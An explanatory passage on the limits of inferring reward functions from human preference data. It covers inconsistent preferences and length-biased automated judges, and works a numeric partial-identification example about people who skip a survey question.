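Developers face a similar problem when they infer a reward function from people's choices. Skalse and colleagues' results on comparisons assume that the model of human error is correct. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) discusses what can go wrong when such assumptions fail. For instance, if people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match their preferences. And if the only ratings come from an automated judge that favours long responses, collecting more ratings makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased towards length.

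Frauen and colleagues suggest *partial identification*, in which researchers report every answer compatible with the data and the assumptions they are willing to make, instead of adding assumptions until only one answer remains. They propose this as a direction for research on preference data and don't report any results.

Suppose developers ask 1,000 people to choose between a blunt response and a flattering one. Of the 800 who answer, 480 (60%) prefer the blunt one. A standard reward model would learn from these answers and ignore the 200 people who skipped the question. But those 200 might all have preferred the flattering response, or all the blunt one. The true share who prefer the blunt response could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 68%, so the data alone don't show which response the majority prefers.

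If the developers also assume that the share among people who skipped is within ten percentage points of the share among those who answered, the range narrows to between 58% and 62%. The conclusion that a majority prefers the blunt response depends on that assumption.
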